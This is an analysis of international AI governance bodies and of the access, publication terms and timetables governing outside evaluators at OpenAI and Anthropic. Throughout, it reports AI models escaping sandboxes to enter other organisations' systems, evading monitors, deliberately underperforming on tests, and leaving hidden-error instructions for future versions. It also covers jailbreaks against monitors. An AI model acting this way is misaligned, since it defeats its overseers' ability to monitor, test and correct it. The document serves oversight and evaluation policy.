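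For now, they would have little to decide about evaluation. In Magliveras's account, the organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include matching countries that need AI technology with those that supply it, training people, coordinating technical standards and governance rules, and sharing good practice. They do not include testing models or inspection. Countries have little reason to fear the year's notice, though it is longer than Tarn's 90 days, because it would only hold them to duties such as sharing good practice.

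The Council may set up further bodies, so members could add testing later. Сытник's *Интеллектуальное большинство*, a Russian analysis of the agreement, points to several gaps that would matter if they did. The organisation has no permanent independent body of scientific experts. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. The organisation can accept money from companies if the Council approves, and the agreement doesn't limit how much one donor can give. A developer could therefore become a major funder of the body that tested its models.

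WAICO might have more influence through standards than through formal power. The Business Times argues that the organisation doesn't need authority to shape how the world uses AI. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* notes that many members have little AI expertise of their own, and leaves open whether WAICO will bring real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. If 38 countries learned to test AI from Chinese specialists, and ten others followed the International Network's guidance, a later global agreement would have to reconcile two sets of methods. Kenya could help prevent this split, since it belongs to the network and has also signed the WAICO agreement. Singapore, another member of the network, was considering an invitation to join WAICO.

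The United States may make such double membership harder. It leads Pax Silica, an alliance meant to secure the supply of AI and chips against dependence on China. Сытник reports that Washington has drafted a warning that members could lose their place in the alliance if they also join the competing Chinese system. The draft is a political demand, and no procedure for expulsion exists. Kazakhstan, which joined Pax Silica in June and then became a founding member of WAICO, would probably be the first test. This condition works in the opposite direction from those Tarn might attach, because it lets a country take part in one arrangement only if it stays out of another.

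China's ambassador to Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join WAICO before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. If the United States joined, it would have one vote in a body where China's partners hold most of the others. The US administration, which objects to international control of AI, is unlikely to want that, even though WAICO currently controls nothing.

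### What states want before they let others in

The most common condition is secrecy. A government institute may learn how a model is built or discover a way to improve its performance, and another country could use either to build stronger systems. Results can also be sensitive, because a report on how well a model hacks would also interest hackers and intelligence services. Adan and colleagues add that companies may be less willing to give one institute voluntary access if they know it will share the results with others.

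The risk of a leak grows with the number of institutes that hold the information. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of ten institutes leaks it is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. In practice, the institute with the weakest security is likely to account for most of the risk, so developers have reason to care which institutes receive the information.

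States can limit what they share. Institutes can exchange testing software and agree on what counts as an incident without revealing anything about a particular model. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about why and how evaluators ran a test, while withholding dangerous details such as biological data or working jailbreaks. Adan and colleagues suggest sharing methods of evaluating national security risks only between countries that already exchange intelligence. This last option would protect secrets best, but it would exclude China.

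They also propose tiers of membership for the network. Core members would vote and see everything, associates would see some things without voting, and observers would join particular projects. The others might find it hard to accept China's government, but individual Chinese scientists, university centres or research organisations could join as associates or observers. The network could also try out new participants in some working groups that exist for a fixed period. When rivals evaluate AI together, this seems a better trial than full membership with a right to leave, because an untrustworthy newcomer would see only what one project required. However, the newcomer has less reason to stay if it suspects that the trial will never lead to anything more.

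Sovereignty is a separate objection that better security doesn't resolve. A government may trust every inspector to keep quiet and still refuse to let foreigners decide what its companies may release. The American position is an example. Respect for national sovereignty has been a principle of China's approach to AI governance since 2023, and WAICO follows the same principle. A body can meet this objection by reporting its findings to each government and leaving the decision to them, as the network in effect does. The body then depends on governments to act against companies that bring them revenue and prestige.

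States also want a say in who inspects them, and a government could ask for the right to refuse individual inspectors, as in nuclear inspections. Few people have the skills to examine a frontier developer, and many of them have worked for its rivals or for a foreign government, so if governments could refuse inspectors, there might be nobody left to send. As a compromise, each side could name one member of a team and those two could choose the third, as in arbitration between states. Tarn's government could then keep out a person it distrusted without picking the whole team.

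Export rules can override an access agreement even when all parties are satisfied with it. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's home country, even if it happens inside the United States. The more of a model's inner workings a foreign evaluator sees, the more likely the developer is to need a licence. In June 2026 the United States suspended foreign access to Anthropic models. Unless such an order exempts evaluators, a foreign institute will lose access along with ordinary customers, whatever the developer has promised. To rely on its access, an institute would therefore need assurances from both the American government and the developer.

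### Plans for something stronger

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose the strongest powers. They want the United States and China to lead a group of countries in limiting both the size of training runs and dangerous research, to prevent anyone from building superintelligence before it can be done safely. Existing AI applications would remain available. Because the parties wouldn't trust each other, verification is central to the plan and relies on tracking AI chips. A body that can block training can act before a finished model fails a test, but states would also have the most to gain by cheating under such a regime.

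Haydn Belfield, an AI governance researcher, has proposed a more gradual route. His International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would begin with evaluations and later move to trial audits of data centres. It would monitor how countries regulate their frontier developers and bring their rules closer together. This suits agreements in which states make the promises but companies hold the models, because the agency would check whether each government supervises its companies properly. Belfield would support the agency with a chip agreement that let countries import advanced chips only if the agency had certified their regulation. This would have a similar effect to the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. The effect would be strong for countries with no other source of chips and weaker for China, which is developing its own.

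Starting with evaluations and adding audits later would let a government see how the agency handles secrets before it lets auditors into a data centre. Calling the first audits a trial would also let the agency make mistakes without setting a precedent. But somebody has to decide when the evaluation phase is over, and if every member has to agree, one reluctant government can block audits indefinitely.

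A trial audit would also have to account for how quickly a developer can train a model. If a data centre has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40% of that capacity, the centre performs 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A very large training run of 10²⁶ operations would then take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If auditors come twice a year, the developer could fit six such runs between visits. The auditors could count every chip and still not know what the chips had been used for, unless that use had been recorded.

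The Safe AI Forum's November 2026 paper on verification is about this kind of problem. Shih and colleagues, who include both Chinese and Western researchers, start from the aims of AI governance and ask how to turn them into concrete claims that another country can check. They present approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure as complementary.

A single claim can show why a government might want all three. Suppose Tarn says it has trained no model with more than 10²⁶ operations since March. Under oversight, people would read its records and question its staff. They might notice something nobody had thought to measure, but they would also see many of Tarn's secrets.

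A mathematical proof can reveal much less. Tarn could run its training records through a public formula that turns any file into a short fingerprint, and give the other country only the fingerprint. An inspector whom both sides trust could later examine the records and run the formula again. The fingerprint would be different if Tarn had altered the file. A match would not show that the file was complete, since Tarn might have left out a training run at the start.

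Meters built into the chips or the data centre could reveal the missing run. They would give no information about chips that Tarn kept somewhere else, so people who can question staff and follow deliveries would again be useful for finding those.

The other country would also have to trust the meter. Chinese officials have little reason to trust a device designed by an American company, and American officials would feel the same about a Chinese one. Shih and colleagues therefore address research on verification that both sides can trust, and they want public authorities and companies to take part in the testing. The two governments could start this work under an exchange of testing practices, with each trying to break the other's devices in its own laboratory, before either let a foreign inspector into a working data centre.

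## What access and authority developers give to outside evaluators

Governments may need years to build a meter that both sides trust, but a few outside evaluators already work in developers' offices, on laptops that the developers issue. How much these evaluators can learn depends largely on their contracts. One contract might let an evaluator read any training log and publish whatever it concludes, while another might limit the evaluator to a single system for a few weeks and require permission to describe it.

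### Seven questions for a contract

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions for a developer and an evaluator to settle before the work begins.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; limits on what those agents can do; model alignment | All three at a minimum, and more later |
| How do they gather information? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the access of a comparable employee |
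| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until the work is done; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When the developer likes; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Until continuous work is feasible, on a schedule and after set events |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protection | Agree all of them in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
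| Who hears of a serious problem? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board, and eventually a government body |

The emphasis on internal agents reflects what earlier evaluators found. When METR attacked Anthropic's monitors in March, basic jailbreaks reliably got past them, even when the monitor had a warning about the attack. OpenAI was not running the monitors that read models' reasoning on the cybersecurity tests from which models broke into Hugging Face. An evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model could not have discovered either problem.

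Evaluators can also check systems, staff and documents against one another. An evaluator might read in a company document that monitors cover nearly all agent traffic, hear about an exception from an engineer, and run a live test to see which account is correct. Under the proposal, a developer that refuses a request for access must give the evaluator a specific reason.

Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to stay permanently because developers constantly change their internal systems. They point to American nuclear plants, which each have at least two resident inspectors, and to the regulator that keeps staff at banks with assets above $500 billion. Fixed periods are easier to plan, but nobody knows in advance how long a review will take. METR and Redwood Research expected to spend two days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face incident and needed six. They had to review about 1,300 transcripts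 and 1.2 million message-board entries, and the AI-assisted analysis alone used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. Four investigations of that size a year would use about $1.6 million in credits, so a non-profit would struggle to sustain such work at several developers without large, steady funding.

An evaluator who works permanently at a developer may become too friendly with its staff. The paper's remedy is to have colleagues who do not work at the developer review the findings periodically. If the developer decides when evaluators visit, it may invite them when it expects a good result and postpone the visit when it doesn't.

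Publication terms have varied a good deal. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared their most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR needed each company's approval to disclose that company's secrets, but not for the report itself. Charnock and colleagues say the report notes that METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. They propose letting developers redact sensitive information but not merely unfavourable findings, and having evaluators state whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

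After a bad finding, the developer would publish which recommendations it intends to adopt, a plan for adopting them, and later progress reports. None of the paper's options would let an evaluator stop a training run or a release. Even escalating to a government only informs someone who might have that power. An embedded evaluator's authority is therefore mostly the ability to inform others, so the right to publish matters more than it may appear to in a contract.

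### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord settles few of these questions. President Trump signed it with Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Musk for xAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. As Business Standard describes the text, each company accepts four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
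2. An internal team checks whether these controls, and the company's monitoring and detection, actually work. The team also sees that the company fixes any problem.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same systems function as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the outside evaluator, and is responsible for getting problems fixed.

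The board committee is the most substantial part of the accord, because it lets the evaluator report to someone above the managers whose work is under review. But the accord does not establish a common auditor or a single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to develop standards themselves. Business Standard mentions no rules on how much access evaluators receive, how long they stay or what they may publish. If the accord contains no such rules, a company could keep its promise by hiring one firm for a short review and sending the results to its own directors.

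The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, the accord is not legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

### OpenAI's first phase

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying the work supports its commitments under the accord.

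| Evaluator | What it examines | Length and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings published as the work progresses |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and separately how well its monitors work | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, for the first assessment |
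| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks |

Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) adds that the scope of METR's monitor assessment was still under discussion, and that Transluce plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses test results when it decides whether to release a model. The Transluce study could be the most revealing, because a developer can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

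METR has the most discretion of the four evaluators. Within the agreed access and resources, it decides what to look for in one reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, which can encourage reward hacking. METR will sample checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), records of the model's attempts, and records of what the monitors flagged.

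Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers specialise in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. This work may well benefit OpenAI, but people outside the company should not treat it as an independent check.

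### Four claims about subversion

Apollo's pilot starts from four claims that the evidence might support or undermine:

- Training did not reward the model for subversion, which here means covertly working against its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

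With this design, readers know what a good result would mean. In a piece on trustworthy third-party evaluations, OpenAI argues that the most useful reports state which claim the test was designed to examine. On its own, "Apollo found no subversion" is ambiguous, because Apollo might have searched the training data, run tests, or read the logs of internal use.

The claim about internal use is also only as reliable as the claim about detection. Suppose a model made three attempts at subversion during internal use. If monitors independently catch each attempt half the time, they have a 12.5% chance of missing all three. If they catch only one in twenty, that chance rises to 86%, and a clean record is almost no evidence that the model made no attempts. There is some reason to worry about detection. Charnock and colleagues report OpenAI's finding that its model Astra, when prompted, could deliberately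 underperform on tests while evading monitors built to catch this.

Apollo Research argues that tests of the finished model will not be enough to assess scheming, in which a model pretends to follow instructions while pursuing another goal. Signs of scheming may appear in the model's reasoning partway through training, then disappear from view because the model has learned to express that reasoning innocuously. Apollo therefore wants outsiders to study the whole training run. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the kind of behaviour such a study might find. OpenAI found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

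Testing only agreed claims can miss dangers that nobody foresaw when agreeing on them. Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. METR's open search partly makes up for this, but only for a single training run.

### How far this is from employee-like access

On 12 September, Sam Altman promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI now says they receive some of the same resources its researchers use, including source code, training data, checkpoints, monitoring systems and discussions with staff. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described this as deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

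Apollo's evaluators have much less freedom than an ordinary OpenAI employee. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If other staff approach the Apollo team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the material looks bad. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in the same NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio, that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She added that "nobody has access to internal Slack," the messaging system where colleagues discuss their work.

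Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation as easily as what it finds in files. If an approved engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, for example, Apollo can report this only after finding logs that establish the gap or getting formal confirmation from OpenAI. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't publish the engineer's account. The rule protects OpenAI from the publication of unconfirmed remarks, but it also makes much of what the public learns depend on the quality of the logs OpenAI keeps.

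Apollo does not claim these terms are sufficient. It believes a truly independent evaluation needs access equal to an employee's, including all relevant data, logs and documentation, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*. John Steidley of Palisade Research, another safety group, says that without training data, an outsider can't tell whether a model accepts being shut down because it is safe or because its developer trained it to pass that particular test.

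OpenAI defends the pilots by saying that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also points out that evaluators may ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. Mowshowitz accepts that the pilots plausibly meet the accord, but he objects that OpenAI cited the accord in its announcement and left out Altman's much stronger pledge. To him, this suggests that the company is backing away from the pledge. He hopes that he is wrong and that the pilots will lead to something better.

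The November terms improve on what OpenAI allowed in the summer in at least one respect, since Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The researchers found several vulnerabilities, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, which a permanent evaluator could have done by running the attacks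 again.

### The employees who talked to evaluators

Evaluators also need employees willing to be frank with them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in person that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, which adds that talking to METR was his job. He believes that OpenAI fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said that in his exit call OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations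 and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang warned that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outsiders would now fear for their jobs.

OpenAI denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it said the three researchers had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company also said its investigation had confirmed misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside firm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, notes that OpenAI did not claim to have told the three what the additional breach was. He says most people outside the company who discussed the case believed the researchers.

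Nobody outside OpenAI has seen enough evidence to settle the matter. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak, and it may have good reasons not to describe a leak publicly. But if Korbak's account of the meeting is accurate, his colleagues cannot know which conversations with an evaluator are safe.

The three wrote to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging it to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and its staff. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations. Balesni had feared the company would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR, but six weeks later METR was among the four evaluators OpenAI chose. Korbak was still dissatisfied and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

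The dismissals make the November rules on staff look worse. Employees on the approved list at least know that they may talk to Apollo, but an employee who isn't on it and has noticed something alarming knows that OpenAI will be brought into the conversation before they can discuss the problem in any depth. After October, some will probably decide to keep quiet. Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts preserve whistleblowing rights, mainly as a protection for evaluators, but employees need that protection at least as much.

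### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic has promised broader access to an evaluator whose independence is more open to question. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) says that embedded evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, including the ability to observe models during training, follow the decisions behind them and speak directly to employees. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work, which includes attacking models to find flaws, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that it was still working out many of the details, and that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

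Each company expects to spend at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes the spending as building evaluation capacity, whereas Accenture's press release, published by Investing News Network as *Accenture and Anthropic Partner to Build Team of Embedded Evaluators at Anthropic*, refers more broadly to AI safety. The total may therefore be a poor guide to how many evaluators will work in Anthropic's offices.

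Anthropic pays for Accenture's evaluation work, but Accenture's other business with Anthropic is a more worrying commercial tie. Accenture earns around $70 billion a year, so $200 million a year of evaluation work would be about 0.3% of its revenue, if Anthropic's entire contribution went to Accenture. Accenture also helps large companies adopt AI and runs a joint business group with Anthropic. If its evaluators published a damning report on Anthropic's models, their colleagues would have to keep selling services built on those models. Anthropic presents Accenture's experience with these companies as an advantage, because Accenture understands how businesses use AI in practice.

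Anthropic regards the payment as temporary and said that funding should in the long run come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. It was also in talks for METR to carry out parts of the embedded evaluation with METR's own money. The arrangement with Accenture is not exclusive, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

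A non-profit that covers its own costs avoids the commercial objection, but its independence can still be doubted. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. METR's terms with Anthropic also give the company some influence over what METR publishes. Tom's Guide reported that when METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

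### Both companies against the minimum conditions

On the day Anthropic named Accenture, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which lists five conditions. The verdicts below are judgments based on the published terms.

| Condition | OpenAI's four pilots | Anthropic with Accenture |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators with editorial control and no other significant business with the developer | Largely met by METR; doubtful for Goodfire | Not met, because of the joint business group |
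| Several evaluators with different expertise | Met | Promised, with one named at the start |
| Openness about methods, access, terms and findings, and a direct line to the board | Partly met, but OpenAI can keep supporting evidence out of reports | Undecided when announced |
| Protection from retaliation, including secure funding | Unclear | Unclear, and Anthropic provides the funding |
| Access equal to that of senior staff who do similar work | Not met | Promised but not yet specified |

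OpenAI gave narrow access to mostly independent evaluators, while Anthropic promised wide access and began with a business partner. Anthropic's approach could work better for finding and fixing flaws, since even a friendly evaluator has no reason to hide a bug from the company paying it to look. OpenAI's approach is better for informing the public, because Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits of what they saw and readers can discount their conclusions accordingly. Readers of a favourable report from a business partner can't tell whether the evaluator found few flaws or left some out.

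The companies also differ in how the evaluations are designed. OpenAI has published claims that Apollo may find to be false, while Anthropic's announcement lists activities. Anthropic could easily publish such claims, because it wants embedded evaluators to verify that it keeps its safety commitments. For instance, an evaluator with access to the usage logs could test whether Anthropic waited the promised 14 days before using each new model to improve future ones.

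The letter's signatories include Jacob Steinhardt, the chief executive of Transluce, and Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the GovAI paper. The two sets of proposals are therefore not independent, which makes their close agreement less surprising. Two months later, Transluce accepted access from OpenAI that it openly describes as less than an employee's. That was probably sensible for a first pilot, but developers may conclude that evaluators will accept less than the minimum. Developers would take the conditions more seriously if evaluators announced in advance which terms would make them refuse a second contract.

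### What government institutes get

Government institutes do not depend on developers for income, and they can draw on national security expertise that most non-profits lack. But their access to models also depends on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute as voluntary.

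The agreements have produced useful work. The American centre received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user, and continued to test it after release. The centre found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of other protections. Its staff then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. The combined attack succeeded about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI also worked with government testers on its safeguards against biological misuse.

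OpenAI gave outside assessors early checkpoints and final launch candidates of o3, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). The assessors included both institutes, METR and Apollo. Access to models is valuable, but it reveals much less about how a developer monitors its own agents, so it does not replace embedded evaluation.

In its account of its agreements with the institutes, OpenAI mentions no end date, notice period or penalty for stopping. Presumably either side can end the agreements. A government that lost access could respond by passing a law, which METR and Apollo cannot do. An institute can also lose its usefulness even if the agreement continues, if a developer hands over each model too late for much testing.

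## Who controls the timetable

Tarn's original contract gives the foreign institute two weeks with every new model before release. Suppose Tarn finishes training a model on 1 March, and its engineers start using it a week later. Tarn hands the model to the institute on 1 May and releases it on 15 May. After some argument about redactions, the institute publishes its findings on 30 June. Tarn has fully complied with its contract, but its engineers worked with the model for nearly eight weeks before any outsider tested it, and customers used it for more than six weeks before they could read the results.

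### Five dates

The contract sets how long the institute has and the latest day it can start, but Tarn chose nearly everything else. A developer may control up to five dates, and each gives it a different advantage.

| Date | What a developer can do by setting it |
|---|---|
| When evaluation starts | Wait until it has announced the launch and a bad result is awkward to act on |
| How long evaluators have | Leave too little time to follow up a surprise |
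| When a model counts as deployed | Use the model inside the company without owing anyone a test |
| When findings appear | Let customers adopt the model first |
| When the trial ends or is renewed | Let it lapse before a model it would rather keep to itself |

If Tarn's trial had expired on 30 April, for example, Tarn could have released the model on 15 May without showing it to the institute.

The start date can also change the result. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20% during one stage of training. A model may behave better when it detects signs of a test, so evaluators who see only the finished version may judge it too favourably. If the deadline is short, evaluators may also ignore something unexpected to finish their planned tests.

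### From Seoul to "up to 30 days"

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu, signed voluntary safety commitments. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The text's only deadline was for each company to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next AI summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

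Anyone could check whether a company had published a framework by the deadline, but testing had no such deadline. The companies promised to assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to consider the results of outside evaluations where appropriate.

Developers have kept much of this freedom in their frameworks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's and Google's frameworks provide for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's provides for it "when available and feasible". Neither phrase entitles an evaluator to demand access to a model on a particular day.

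Testing periods have varied from days to months. OpenAI gave outside testers access to its o1 series for about six weeks, from early August to mid-September 2024. The testers worked with successive snapshots of the models, at different stages of training and safeguard development, so they probably had less time with anything close to the version customers received.

By May 2026, five large US developers had voluntary agreements to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release. The center had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. In June, President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes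 30 days as the maximum, so a developer that gave access only three days before release could claim to have complied.

The administration finalised its testing framework by the start of August but was still keeping it confidential in September. OpenAI submitted Astra for review, and Altman called the process "productive". Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or say that a review took place, so the public may never learn how many of the 30 days the reviewers had.

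| Outside testing in 2026 | Time allowed | What set the dates | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's review of internal models at four developers | 16 February to 16 March | An agreed window | METR |
| METR's attack on Anthropic's agent monitors | Three weeks in March | A one-off agreement | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitors | 21 July to 11 August | An agreed pilot | The Straits Times |
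| METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Six days | An incident | Charnock and colleagues |
| US government testing | Up to 30 days | A planned release | CBS News |
| OpenAI's pilots with Transluce and Apollo Research | Six weeks and four months | Agreed pilots | Transluce; Apollo Research |

Most of these periods concern a developer's internal systems or training. They don't show how long outsiders had access to any particular model before its launch.

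### Models that never launch

An evaluator entitled to test every model 30 days before release has no right to test a model that the developer never plans to release. In May and June 2026, OpenAI began reinforcement learning on several research models that it did not intend to release to the public. According to OpenAI, one of these models drove the attack on Hugging Face.

Models can also cause trouble inside a company while it is preparing them for release. In July OpenAI described a model that often kept trying when it reached the limits of its sealed test environment, and looked for ways to act outside it. Earlier models had stopped and gone back to the user.

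One remedy is to count a model as deployed when the developer's staff first use it for ordinary work. In the opening example, Tarn would have had to give the institute access in early March. But this definition would not have covered the model behind the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI was only training and testing. A stricter definition would apply when a model first runs code or uses tools, since it can then affect other systems. Evaluators would then probably be entitled to access during training, when developers are most protective of their methods.

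### How quickly a result ages

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in t months. The table compares doubling times of four and eight months.

| Time that passes | Growth if length doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every eight months |
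|---|---|---|
| A six-week test | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| A quarter | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| A one-year trial | 8 times | 2.8 times |

Suppose the best systems can complete eight-hour tasks when a trial begins. At the faster rate, they can complete tasks of about ten hours after six weeks, 13 or 14 hours after a quarter, and 64 hours after a year. If the hardest task in the institute's tests takes 16 hours, the best systems will reach that limit after four months. Evaluators therefore have to be able to replace their tests during a one-year trial.

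The arithmetic assumes smooth progress, but developers improve their systems in jumps, so the change in any given six weeks may be nothing or a great deal. A system that can handle tasks eight times as long also isn't necessarily eight times as risky.

A test of one fixed model stays accurate until someone retrains the model or gives it new tools, but a judgment about a developer's safeguards goes out of date quickly because the developer keeps changing both the safeguards and the models they have to contain. METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitors as they stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while they worked. Their public summary appeared on 22 October. In those three months, the length of task that monitored agents could complete would have grown by a factor of about 1.7 at the faster rate. The findings could still help OpenAI fix its monitors, but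 a reader in October could conclude very little from them about how safe the company was by then.

### Who stops and who restarts

A developer also controls the timetable when it suspends work. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded to the Hugging Face attack by immediately stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then let workloads resume one at a time. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned run and many workloads involving Astra were still on hold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI presented the measures as part of a broader tightening of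 standards and not simply a reaction to the attack.

OpenAI described these as its own decisions and said it intended to involve outside organisations as its approach developed. METR and Redwood were testing its monitors during some of the same weeks, and OpenAI later said their findings had helped strengthen its safeguards. The two organisations may therefore have influenced what OpenAI fixed, but in OpenAI's account, no outsider had a say in when training could resume.

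Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations from 23 July. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* counts four reported cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. A halt may well be prudent after such incidents, but it can also use up the time outside evaluators have to run tests. A fixed-term agreement should therefore extend the term by the number of days the developer suspends testing.

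OpenAI had to stop again in September, after a research model that should have been training offline got around the network restrictions on the 20th and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Under the rules OpenAI published in August, its teams should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false. If this alert had the highest priority, OpenAI exceeded its own limit by about two hours.

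OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, the company had teams of its own AI agents try to escape from its research environments. Some succeeded by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, though there may be routes that take more effort. The public heard about the restart on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed, in reports such as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

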